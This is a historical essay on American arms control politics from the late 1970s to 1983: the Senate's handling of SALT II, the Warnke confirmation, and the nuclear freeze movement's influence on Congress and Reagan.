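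In a Soviet attack on American missile silos, more than 2,000 warheads would have had to arrive on a tight schedule, because the explosion of one can destroy another on its way to the same silo. Nobody had ever tried anything like it. The Soviet accuracy tests that Podvig examined covered about 6,300 kilometres, but in an attack the missiles would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000.

Nitze replied that the submarines and bombers were suited mainly to attacking cities, and that a president who attacked Soviet cities would lose American ones in return. He argued that a president facing that choice might give in. Soviet leaders would know this and take more risks in places like the Middle East, so they would benefit from their advantage even if they never launched a missile. This version of the argument is harder to refute because it depends on what leaders believe rather than on what missiles can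 do. In 1978 McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, called the growing danger to the Minuteman missiles "unpleasantly real" but Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible".

The thesis's weak point is that Soviet leaders would have had to bet their country on a president doing nothing after the largest attack in history. Evidence that they thought they had this advantage is also hard to find. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, published in 1981, called the thesis "exclusively Western" and noted that no Soviet authority supported it. If perceptions mattered as much as Nitze believed, American hawks were also taking a risk by announcing so often that the United States was about to become weak. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

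### Forty votes against Paul Warnke

Carter gave the hawks an early target when he nominated Paul Warnke to be both director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and chief SALT negotiator. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, thought each superpower was building weapons mainly because the other was, and had compared the two to apes on a treadmill. At the meeting in Carter's home town, he had argued that the balance was "not too bad" and that a lasting agreement would preserve it better than new American weapons, which would add nothing militarily.

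Nitze had once been Warnke's superior and friend. He was restrained in his first appearance before the Senate, but in his second he attacked Warnke for having opposed the B-1, the Trident submarine and MIRVs for the Minuteman. He wanted the United States to rebuild its strength before it negotiated. Most people, however, remembered his answer to a senator's question, which implied that he was a better American than Warnke. Nitze later said he had misunderstood what he heard.

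On 9 March 1977 the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke as director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency by 70 votes to 29, and as chief negotiator by only 58 to 40. Confirmation required only a majority, but 34 senators can block a treaty. If the same 40 senators opposed a treaty Warnke negotiated, Carter would have to win over at least seven of them and keep the support of every other senator.

The vote gave Carter a reason to worry about hawks before he had negotiated anything, though it didn't predict how the Senate would vote on a treaty, since a senator could distrust Warnke and still like the treaty. Eleven more senators opposed him as negotiator than as head of the agency, so those senators objected to what he might agree to in the talks. Warnke left the government in late 1978, with the treaty still unfinished.

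### The Democrats who went to Reagan

Most of the neoconservative Democrats had supported Carter in 1976, some with little enthusiasm. They expected a share of the foreign policy posts, and the Coalition for a Democratic Majority sent him a list of more than 50 names. Only one person on the list got a job, as negotiator on the future status of Micronesia. Warnke's nomination confirmed their suspicion that the McGovern wing had won after all.

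Reagan joined the board of the Committee on the Present Danger in 1979. He admired an article by Jeane Kirkpatrick that attacked Carter for undermining friendly dictators while tolerating hostile communist ones. In January 1980, a month after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Kirkpatrick, Podhoretz and several others went to the White House hoping that Carter had changed his mind about Moscow. Carter told them that his policy had been consistent, and Kirkpatrick decided to support Reagan.

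Not everyone broke with the Democratic Party. Jackson campaigned for Carter in 1980, and Moynihan stayed a Democrat. Kirkpatrick did not register as a Republican until 1985, years after Reagan made her ambassador to the United Nations. Under Reagan, Perle went to the Pentagon and Pipes joined the National Security Council staff. Reagan put Rostow in charge of the arms control agency that Warnke had run, and sent Nitze to negotiate with the Soviets over medium-range missiles in Europe.

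## SALT II in the Senate, 1979–1980

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the full Senate never voted on it. Carter asked for a delay in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Participants disagreed about whether he had already lost the fight for ratification before the invasion.

### The offer of March 1977

During the 1976 campaign Carter let Moscow know that he favoured signing SALT II on the basis of the Vladivostok ceilings. Once in office he wanted deeper cuts, and in March 1977 his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took two offers to Moscow. The main one would have lowered the ceiling of 2,400 to between 1,800 and 2,000 and cut Soviet heavy missiles from 308 to 150. The fallback stayed close to Vladivostok and, according to Croker, left the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles for later talks.

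Brezhnev rejected both proposals. Carter had made his terms public before presenting them, which the Soviets took for propaganda, and he was criticising their human rights record at the same time. The historian Oyos thinks Carter treated negotiation as a formality on the way to a goal he believed no responsible leader could refuse. But Soviet leaders had already bargained for years over the numbers he wanted to replace.

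Jackson had influenced the offer. He had breakfast with Carter that winter and followed up with a memo rejecting the Vladivostok terms. Platt (1982), in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, writes that the administration adopted several of Jackson's recommendations largely in the hope of winning his support. The offer did not win him over. Negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get, but Carter had done so in public. When he agreed two years later to let the Soviets keep all 308 of their heavy missiles, opponents could quote his earlier position against him.

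### What the treaty limited

SALT II was to run until the end of 1985. Its main limits were:

| | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Missiles with MIRVs plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 |
| Warheads on one ICBM | 10 at most |
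| Heavy ICBMs | 308 for the Soviet Union, none for the United States |

The provision in the last row was the hardest to defend. Jackson had asked for equality in 1972, but the treaty allowed the Soviet Union 308 heavy missiles and the United States none. Supporters answered that the American military had no plans for a heavy missile and that the treaty allowed the MX, a new ICBM that could carry ten warheads. They also valued the limit of ten warheads per missile because the Soviet SS-18 was large enough to carry more. This was a good argument about what Moscow might do next, but it did not address Nitze's concern about the warheads Moscow could already deploy.

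The treaty's totals did not include the Backfire bomber. Instead, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union did not intend to make the plane capable of intercontinental missions and would not raise its production rate. At Vienna, Carter asked him to confirm that the rate was 30 a year, but Gromyko refused to answer. The argument continued the next day, when Carter said Moscow was putting the summit at risk. Croker reports that Brezhnev finally threw up his hands, confirmed the number and said, "There, another Soviet concession!"

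Moscow's promise about the Backfire bomber did not satisfy many senators. The plane could probably reach the United States on a one-way flight, so Moscow seemed to be promising not to give it an ability it already had. The first production version also had a probe for refuelling in flight. The copy of the promise attached to the treaty was in English and had Vance's signature but no Soviet one. The Backfire was a minor military issue because Soviet ICBMs could do far more damage. But senators who had trouble explaining throw-weight to voters could easily explain that the treaty did not count the Backfire as a bomber.

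A separate protocol barred both sides from deploying ground-launched or sea-launched cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. The United States did not expect to have such missiles ready before then, so the ban had little immediate effect. Critics feared that Moscow would demand an extension when the protocol expired and that a future president would find it hard to refuse. European allies shared this worry because NATO wanted cruise missiles to counter new Soviet weapons aimed at Western Europe.

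Verification became harder just as the talks were ending, because the United States lost its listening posts in northern Iran in the revolution early in 1979. The posts had picked up signals from Soviet missile tests. Partly for this reason, Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, withheld his support for the treaty after the Vienna summit. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he testified on 25 July that briefings in Washington had since convinced him that Moscow could not commit a "militarily significant" violation without being caught.

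Toon's standard left room for smaller violations that might go unnoticed. The Senate Intelligence Committee considered how well the United States could monitor Soviet forces without a treaty. According to a White House statement of 5 October published by the American Presidency Project, the committee concluded that SALT II would make monitoring easier because Moscow could hide more without it. This is a strong argument for ratifying the treaty even if monitoring was imperfect, though it could not reassure a senator who expected Moscow to cheat.

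### The arguments in the hearings

Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, made a modest case for the treaty and did not claim that it would reduce spending. In a May 1979 statement reprinted by the State Department, he said that the United States could maintain the nuclear balance without SALT II, but at greater cost and with less certainty. Without the treaty, he added, the country would need all the increases he already planned and many more.

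The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the treaty cautious support, calling it a modest but useful step. They had wanted the Backfire bomber to count toward the treaty's limits and said so. Croker thinks they accepted its exclusion because they found it tolerable and expected renegotiation to make matters worse. Their support was valuable to Carter because a senator who doubted his toughness could still trust the Chiefs.

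According to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. push in Senate*, Vance warned the Foreign Relations Committee that the Senate could not realistically expect to improve the bargain by amending it. Toon's reason was that Moscow might refuse to talk or might reopen points it had conceded, such as leaving American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory out of the SALT II count. Brezhnev could demand that those aircraft be included if the Senate insisted on counting the Soviet Backfire bomber.

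Carter also warned editors in May that rejection would shake NATO's confidence and leave him unable to ask India to give up nuclear explosions. Toon told the committee that rejection "would not lead to Armageddon", but he expected it to end arms talks for the foreseeable future.

Nitze, Rowny and Jackson attacked the idea that a treaty was acceptable if the United States would be slightly worse off without it. In a speech a few days before the Vienna summit, Jackson compared this reasoning to the appeasement of the 1930s. He and Nitze thought SALT II left Moscow free to improve its missiles and bombers in ways that would tip the balance in its favour. Critics also revived the old charge that a treaty would lull Americans into complacency.

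Rowny's objection carried special weight because he had represented the Joint Chiefs on the delegation for six years. Carter had kept him there to please Jackson. Rowny retired rather than support the treaty, then testified against it, arguing that a more patient American side could have got better terms. Nobody could prove him wrong, but there is little in the record to support him. Brezhnev had refused deep cuts in 1977, and at Vienna he turned down Carter's request for further reductions of 5 per cent a year. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, also disliked the exclusion of the Backfire but supported the treaty, telling the committee that "we didn't negotiate a better one, we negotiated this one".

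Some doves were also unhappy with the treaty. Mark Hatfield, George McGovern and William Proxmire thought its ceilings were too high to be worth much, and they liked the package less after Carter decided in June to build the MX. McGovern concentrated on the next agreement, and on 1 November the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously accepted his declaration on what a SALT III should achieve, according to FAS's *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979). The declaration gave liberals who were disappointed with SALT II a reason to vote for it.

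### Nunn's price

The senators Carter most needed cared at least as much about the defence budget as about the treaty's text. The most important was Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Croker describes him as close to neutral on SALT II and not much worried about the Soviet Backfire bomber. Nunn wanted Carter to commit to raising defence spending by about 5 per cent a year for five years, up from the 3 per cent Carter had promised NATO. Kissinger, who testified on 31 July, also made his support conditional on a larger defence programme.

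This was a large side payment, but Nunn had a serious argument for it. If SALT II only preserved the existing balance, as Brown said, American security still depended on what Congress spent. Weapons promised alongside SALT I were dropped after the vote, and hawks did not want to repeat that trade. One critic made a version of this case in Imprimis' *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979), arguing that the United States had been able to rearm after Pearl Harbor but would not have months to do so in a missile war.

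In September the Senate debated an amendment by Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, to raise its defence targets. John Stennis, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, supported only the part that covered the coming year, according to the Congressional Record. The Senate also adopted the larger increases for later years. On 12 December, Carter announced a five-year plan that came close to Nunn's figure.

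Five days later Carter replied to a joint letter about the treaty from 19 senators, 11 Republicans and 8 Democrats, including Nunn. In *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter (1979) thanked them for praising the defence plan, acknowledged their comments on SALT II's terms, the military balance and Soviet behaviour, and offered to start meetings soon. The money had evidently helped, but it had not settled their doubts. If all 19 had voted no, opponents would have needed only 15 more senators to defeat the treaty.

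The bargain also took time. Late in the year, Robert Byrd, the majority leader, told reporters he doubted that debate could begin before the Senate adjourned on 21 December, according to *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979). He doubted it because the Armed Services Committee would need a week or so to study the five-year plan and because a tax on oil companies' windfall profits was holding up the Senate's business.

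### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

On 30 August 1979 Frank Church, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade of two to three thousand men in Cuba, and he demanded its removal. Church supported SALT II, but he faced a difficult re-election campaign in conservative Idaho, where voters already held his support for the Panama Canal treaties against him. He soon said that the Senate would not approve SALT II while the brigade remained.

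Carter made the problem worse by declaring on 7 September that he would not accept the status quo. The Soviet government answered that the brigade had been in Cuba since 1962 and trained Cuban soldiers. American officials gradually realised that Soviet troops had been there for many years and that earlier administrations had lost track of them. The brigade had no ships or aircraft to transport it, and Brezhnev would not withdraw it.

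In a televised speech on 1 October, Carter announced closer surveillance of Cuba and a stronger American presence in the Caribbean. He said Moscow had given assurances about the brigade, and he asked the Senate to approve SALT II. In effect he accepted the brigade's presence in Cuba, which he had called unacceptable three weeks before.

The discovery of the Soviet brigade in Cuba was relevant to verifying SALT II, although the brigade did not threaten the United States and senators learned nothing from it about Soviet missiles. If the intelligence agencies could overlook a brigade 90 miles from Florida for years, a sceptical senator could reasonably ask what they might miss in Siberia. The comparison was not quite fair, since satellites had watched missile silos far more closely than barracks in Cuba.

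The affair also revived the argument over linkage. Carter insisted that arms control was valuable whatever Moscow did elsewhere, but his administration had not been consistent. Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* quotes Carter as saying in January 1979 that the agreement could lay a basis for "increased friendship" with the Soviet Union. That claim made it reasonable to ask whether SALT had improved Soviet behaviour. In 1978 some officials had also said that Soviet and Cuban intervention in the Horn of Africa would slow the talks. Brian Atwood, who handled relations with Congress for the State Department, later said that such statements had legitimised the opponents' most effective argument.

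### The committee votes

The treaty seemed to recover in October. On or shortly before 25 October, Byrd said he was inclined to support it and predicted a vote before the end of the year. Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* that the treaty had cleared what might be its last big obstacle in the Foreign Relations Committee.

The committee approved the treaty on 9 November by nine votes to six. Two Republicans, Jacob Javits and Charles Percy, supported it, while two Democrats, John Glenn and Richard Stone, joined Howard Baker and three other Republicans in opposing it. The same 60 per cent share of the full Senate would have been seven votes short of the two-thirds majority the treaty needed.

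The committee sorted its conditions by how far they involved Moscow. Some were for American use only, some required formal notice to the Soviet government, and some required its explicit agreement before the treaty could take effect. One condition in the last group required Moscow to accept Brezhnev's statement on the Backfire bomber as legally binding. The committee rejected an amendment to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon, which supporters expected Moscow to refuse. Croker found that committee staff members thought it politically unwise to leave Carter's handling of the bomber untouched.

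The Armed Services Committee had no formal authority over the treaty but held its own hearings from July to October. In December, ten of its 17 members (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Summary of Activities During 1979*, 1980) voted to issue a report that condemned the treaty. None voted against, and the other seven voted "present". Jackson and the Republican John Tower presented the report as the committee's view. The seven, including Nunn and Carl Levin of Michigan, objected that Armed Services should not judge a treaty under another committee's jurisdiction. Their abstentions did not mean they opposed SALT II, and Levin supported it.

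### Tehran and Kabul

On 4 November, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The crisis was not directly connected to the treaty, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved SALT II five days later. But the hostage crisis consumed Carter's time and gave opponents another example of American weakness.

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate but left the treaty before the Senate. Even senators who believed the limits were useful would now find it much harder to explain a vote for an agreement with Brezhnev. Carter could argue that missile limits were most valuable when relations were bad, but he was also punishing the Soviet Union with a grain embargo and preparing to boycott the Moscow Olympics.

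### How many votes Carter had

Rowny later put the number of senators in favour at about 55. In an interview published as U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, he said the treaty had been "dead in the water" for several months before the invasion. He had campaigned against the treaty, so he had a reason to think so, but 55 is believable given that 58 senators had confirmed Warnke as negotiator. Croker, who favoured ratification, was not much more optimistic about its support. He wrote in 1980 that Carter had put off the vote because he did not have the votes, not because of Cuba or Afghanistan.

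Croker writes that Carter asked for a delay shortly after the committee approved the treaty in November. That is hard to reconcile with Carter's letter of 17 December, in which he still hoped for "prompt ratification". He may have wanted more time to find votes without having given up on the treaty. Oyos judges that the outcome was too close to call when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

These estimates are closer than they look. If Rowny was right, Carter needed 12 more votes. He was still talking to 19 senators who were undecided or unsatisfied. He could have won enough of them, but he needed most of the 19, and Rowny may already have counted some of them among the 55.

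### Why the treaty failed

The explanations for SALT II's failure imply different results if the Senate had voted in September 1979, though it could not have done so because the committees were not ready.

Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, argued in a 1981 dissertation that SALT II failed to win Senate approval because its terms were bad. His account implies that the Senate would have rejected the treaty in September, or in any other month, unless Carter had renegotiated it. The treaty's terms on Soviet heavy missiles and the Backfire bomber were real weaknesses. But Senator Sam Nunn was asking mainly for more defense spending, the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, and the Senate Intelligence Committee thought it would help the United States monitor Soviet forces. The flawed terms help explain why some senators firmly opposed SALT II, but they are a weaker explanation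 for why others stayed undecided.

Platt blames SALT II's trouble in the Senate on Carter's management of senators, mostly before June 1979. Officials described the treaty as a small improvement and a step toward a better one, which drew attention to its faults and bored its natural supporters. Vance could not answer detailed questions at a closed hearing in October 1977, and Nunn asked who was in charge of the talks. Glenn waited about eight months for a simple chart he had requested, showing how well the United States could check each limit. Carter also campaigned against Baker in 1978, though he needed Baker to bring in other Republicans.

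Platt's explanation also predicts a shortfall of votes in September, because the damage was already done, but he thinks the same text could have passed if the administration had handled it better. This fits Glenn's case, because the administration could have addressed his concern about verification much earlier. Jackson is harder to explain this way, since Carter gave him a great deal of attention and got nothing in return. Platt concedes that presidential ambition might have decided even Baker's vote.

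A more specific version of the lost-credibility explanation is that the Panama Canal fight made senators less willing to support Carter on SALT II. In 1978 the Senate approved his two treaties handing over the canal by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary each time. Supporters had taken a large political risk for him, and many were reluctant to take another. If this was decisive, senators who had backed him on Panama should have deserted him on SALT, causing the September vote to fail. Baker did desert him, and Church's behaviour over Cuba suggests that he felt the same pressure, though he still favoured the treaty. But Carter's staff had also learned from Panama, and they consulted senators earlier and organised briefings for a group of 23 under Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip. The Senate never held a roll call on SALT II, so nobody can count how many Panama supporters would have voted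 against it.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", the desert region where Soviet-backed Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977 and 1978. He thought the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if the negotiators had finished 8 to 12 months earlier. If outside events blocked the treaty, its chances in September 1979 depend on which events those were. It should have passed then if the cause was the hostage crisis in Tehran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which both came later, but September was the worst month to vote if the cause was the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba.

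Polling is evidence against blaming SALT II's failure entirely on the events of late 1979. In NBC/Associated Press polls that Platt cites, support for the treaty fell from 72 per cent in April to 50 per cent in July and 43 per cent in September. Most of that drop came before the news about the Soviet brigade in Cuba. Gallup found informed Americans about evenly divided in September and again in March 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Many people knew little about SALT, so this support may never have been firm. Senators could also have reacted more strongly to the invasion than poll respondents did.

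In a September vote, the treaty would therefore probably have won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed. Carter's mistakes and long delays had left him with no votes to spare, and the treaty's terms gave doubtful senators respectable reasons to hold out. He was still bargaining with them in December, with some success on defence spending, when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the talks. Brzezinski may be right that a treaty finished in 1978 would have passed, though some of the delay came from American recognition of China, which he had championed. Oyos estimates that the Soviet reaction to that recognition, in December 1978, delayed SALT by three to four months.

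### Observing an unratified treaty

Each government said it would not undercut SALT II as long as the other showed similar restraint, and for several years both mostly kept within its limits. But Moscow did not make the treaty's reduction to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers, which would have required it to scrap 200 to 250 of them. Those cuts were the most concrete thing the United States lost by not ratifying the treaty.

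Reagan, who had called in 1980 for scrapping the treaty, kept to this arrangement after he took office. He accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985 but decided that mutual restraint still served American interests, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. On 26 May 1986 he announced that SALT would no longer set the standard for American forces. That November the United States exceeded the limit of 1,320 by arming one more B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

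## The nuclear freeze movement and Reagan's return to negotiation, 1980–1984

In the SALT fights, presidents had wanted agreements and most of the organised opposition had come from hawks. After Reagan took office in January 1981, the pressure came from people who wanted him to negotiate. He was asking Congress for a vast military build-up and was slow to open talks on long-range missiles, and some of his officials spoke of fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argued that arms control had never lacked proposals, but that domestic politics usually defeated them. The nuclear freeze movement tried to build enough public support to change that.

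### Forsberg's proposal

According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, several peace groups were asking the United States to stop building nuclear weapons unilaterally when Randall Forsberg, who ran a small defence research institute in Massachusetts, spoke to them in December 1979. She urged them to demand that both superpowers stop together, because most Americans would agree to that. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, proposed "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", as well as of missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. She described the freeze as verifiable and as a first step toward reducing the arsenals.

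The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* summarises the details Forsberg later set out. Under the freeze, neither side could make more plutonium or uranium for weapons, assemble new warheads or test missiles. Each could repair existing weapons, replace worn-out ones with the same type, and build replacement submarines that carried existing missiles.

Most people could say yes or no to a freeze without knowing those details. Judging SALT II had required some knowledge of throw-weight and the Backfire bomber, yet a January 1979 poll cited by Platt found that most Americans could not name the countries taking part in SALT.

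A simple proposal could also attract people who wanted different things. Some supporters of SALT expected a freeze to take years to negotiate but endorsed it to push Reagan into talks. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) complained that voters used a black-and-white question to express a general hope for fewer weapons. That was probably true of many of them, and it helps explain why the campaign grew so fast.

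### From town meetings to the ballot

The freeze first went to a vote in western Massachusetts in November 1980, on the day Reagan was elected, and won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. The campaign's leaders put their headquarters in St. Louis rather than on the East Coast to reach beyond the usual protesters. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze.

Most large religious bodies supported the freeze, including the National Council of Churches and the Synagogue Council of America. In October 1982, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a committee of Catholic bishops called for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and rejected any first use of them. But Cardinal Terence Cooke, who oversaw military chaplains, had written in 1981 that deterrence was morally tolerable while the country sincerely looked for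 something better. Most evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear policies, though a Gallup poll reported in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* found that they too would accept a freeze under the right conditions.

The AFL-CIO's endorsement in 1983 was more surprising. The federation had helped Jackson tie Soviet trade to emigration, and its president, Lane Kirkland, had co-chaired the Committee on the Present Danger.

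On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York during a United Nations session on disarmament. Wittner calls it the largest political rally in American history up to that time. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn, and only Arizona rejected it. Wisconsin approved it in September, and eight more states did so on 2 November: New Jersey (66 per cent), Oregon (60), Rhode Island (59), California (52), Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana and North Dakota. Counts of the local votes differ, but the freeze won about nine contests in ten. According to the campaign group Nukewatch, about 18 million people voted on the freeze and 60 per cent supported it.

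These votes bound nobody. California's measure required the governor to write a letter to Washington.

### What the polls measured

Support for the freeze was high and steady. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against, almost the same as six polls the year before. But support depended heavily on the question asked. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982) reported a *New York Times*/CBS poll in which 72 per cent favoured a freeze at existing levels, but only 30 per cent would still favour one if it gave the Soviet Union an advantage. More than half the supporters therefore assumed that the two sides were roughly equal, which was the point Reagan and the movement disagreed about.

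The other weak point in public support for a freeze was concern about Soviet cheating. The Heritage Foundation pointed to two decades of surveys in which Americans opposed agreements that relied on Moscow to police itself. The freeze campaign worded its proposals to address this concern. California's measure, for example, called for a halt that both sides could verify, so a yes vote did not show whether the voter would still support a freeze if verification proved impossible.

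Many voters also wanted a stronger military. In January 1981, according to Platt, 52 per cent of Americans thought the United States should be superior to the Soviet Union and 39 per cent thought it should be equal. Someone who wanted superiority could still vote for a freeze, and politicians on both sides could claim to speak for that voter.

### Would a freeze have favoured Moscow?

Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" and that a freeze would make it permanent. The United States would have to give up the MX missile, the B-1 and Stealth bombers and a new submarine missile, just as it was about to replace older weapons. The Heritage Foundation counted three new or improved American missiles since 1971 and at least 19 Soviet ones. Forsberg's version of the freeze also left air defences and submarine-hunting unrestricted, so the Soviet Union could keep improving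 its defences against bombers and submarines that the United States could not upgrade.

Freeze supporters answered that the United States had more warheads and more bombers with larger payloads. They thought the greater danger came from accurate new missiles that could destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, because they would pressure both governments to fire first in a crisis. A ban on missile tests would have made it harder to improve accuracy. Podvig later found that Soviet missiles of the time were less accurate than American intelligence believed, so the freeze's critics probably exaggerated what the United States would lose by accepting one.

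The critics had a better case on Europe. The Soviet Union had about 600 medium-range missiles that could hit American allies, and the United States had nothing comparable there. In 1979 NATO had agreed to deploy American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. A freeze would have stopped that deployment and left the Soviet missiles in place, and Moscow would have had little reason to trade them away. Forsberg's supporters replied that European security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers. They may have been right militarily, but their argument gave allied governments no way to get the Soviet missiles removed.

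Experts also disagreed about verification. Satellites could detect missile tests and new silos more easily than warhead production, and many aircraft could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Supporters thought a complete ban would be easier to define than a partial one, because negotiators would not have to describe every permitted improvement. But negotiators would still have to define what counted as repair, and critics expected that alone to take years.

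### The charge of Soviet manipulation

In October 1982 Reagan told veterans' groups that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. Asked for evidence at a press conference in November, he said "foreign agents" had helped "instigate" the movement. He relied partly on Barron's *Reader's Digest* article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*.

Forsberg answered him in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. The article suggested that the campaign had followed a speech by Brezhnev in early 1981, but she had published her proposal in April 1980. She said that two Soviet guests had spoken at the campaign's first national conference and urged the Americans to ratify SALT II instead.

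Edward Boland, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that Moscow directed or manipulated the movement. The following March, the FBI reached nearly the same conclusion in a report printed in the Congressional Record (1983). It did not believe the Soviets had "achieved a dominant role" in the movement or directly controlled it, and it attributed the turnout in New York overwhelmingly to independent groups with legitimate concerns.

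The same report described a serious Soviet effort to influence the movement. KGB officers were asking their contacts to attend meetings and help plan demonstrations. The U.S. Peace Council, an affiliate of a Soviet front organisation, had at least one seat on the executive committee for the June rally, and its representatives pressed the committee to criticise only American weapons. The committee's official call eventually named the United States government as its "primary focus".

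Reagan was therefore right that Moscow had tried to influence the movement and had some success with the New York rally. The FBI's public findings do not support his claim that foreign agents helped start it. The charge may have reinforced existing doubts about the movement. In a Time poll after the November elections, 54 per cent thought the movement involved mostly people who had often protested before. Only 32 per cent saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 per cent in June.

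### The freeze in Congress

On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a freeze resolution that was milder than Forsberg's proposal. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how to achieve" a mutual, verifiable freeze and then negotiate reductions.

Jackson, a Democrat, responded with a rival resolution written with the Virginia Republican John Warner. It also promised a freeze, but only after both sides had cut their arsenals to equal and much lower levels. Reagan endorsed it on 31 March. The resolution allowed senators to tell voters that they supported a freeze without stopping any American weapons program.

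In June the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 26 to 4 for a resolution that combined a freeze with approval of SALT II. On 5 August the full House replaced it with a text close to Jackson's, by 204 votes to 202. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, the substitute came from William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican. Reagan had been telephoning members, and he wrote in his diary that the calls had "paid off" (Reagan Foundation, 1982). A switch by one member of the majority would have tied the vote and defeated the substitute.

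Freeze supporters claimed that their movement gained them 20 to 30 House seats in November. The economy was the main issue in that election, so the freeze can explain only part of the gain. Still, the new House was friendlier to the freeze. It debated another freeze resolution for more than 40 hours over seven weeks, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*, and passed it on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149.

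Robert Michel, the Republican leader, said that 13 hours of debate had left the sponsors confused about what their resolution meant, and he compared it to 50 pounds of jello. Opponents attached many amendments before the final vote. The final version still put a freeze before reductions, which its supporters counted as a victory. But the freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time, and it let both sides replace old weapons with new ones of the same type. The resolution only advised the president, and Reagan said he could not responsibly support it.

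The Republican-majority Senate voted 58 to 40 on 31 October to set aside the freeze, which Kennedy had attached to a bill raising the government's debt limit. Supporters of the freeze had expected to lose and mainly wanted every senator on record before the election year.

### The price of the MX

Reagan also needed Congress to pay for the MX missile. Liberals feared it as a first-strike weapon, and nobody had found a convincing way to protect it from a Soviet attack. In April 1983 the Scowcroft commission proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a small single-warhead missile, and seeking arms limits that would favour single-warhead missiles. Several moderates, including the House Democrats Les Aspin and Al Gore, offered to support the MX if Reagan changed his negotiating position. He gave them written assurances in May, and Congress released money for flight tests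 later that month. Some House members voted for both the freeze and the MX within a month.

The clearest commitment the moderates obtained was the "build-down", under which each side would retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. At that ratio, deploying 100 MX missiles with ten warheads each would have required the United States to retire 2,000 older warheads. By the end of October Reagan had put a more complicated version into his proposals at the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), the successor to SALT.

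In 1979 Nunn had asked for more defence spending before he would consider a treaty. The moderates of 1983 did the reverse and asked for arms control proposals in return for funding a weapon. The trade was uneven because Congress could release the money at once, while Reagan could promise only to make Moscow an offer. But to keep their votes, he now had to show that he was negotiating seriously.

Many freeze activists rejected this. In December 1983 the campaign decided to press Congress to stop funding warhead tests and missile tests and deployments, provided that Moscow stopped too. The cutoff would have been a real restriction, but members could no longer support both the freeze and the MX, so the freeze lost votes in Congress.

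### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many administration officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, told Wittner that he had chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to campaign against the movement. He feared the movement would reduce votes in Congress for new weapons and perhaps hurt Reagan in the 1984 election.

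Reagan's language changed early. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." The START talks opened that June. The movement did not persuade Reagan to accept a freeze, but the timing suggests that it affected how he spoke and probably how soon he opened the talks.

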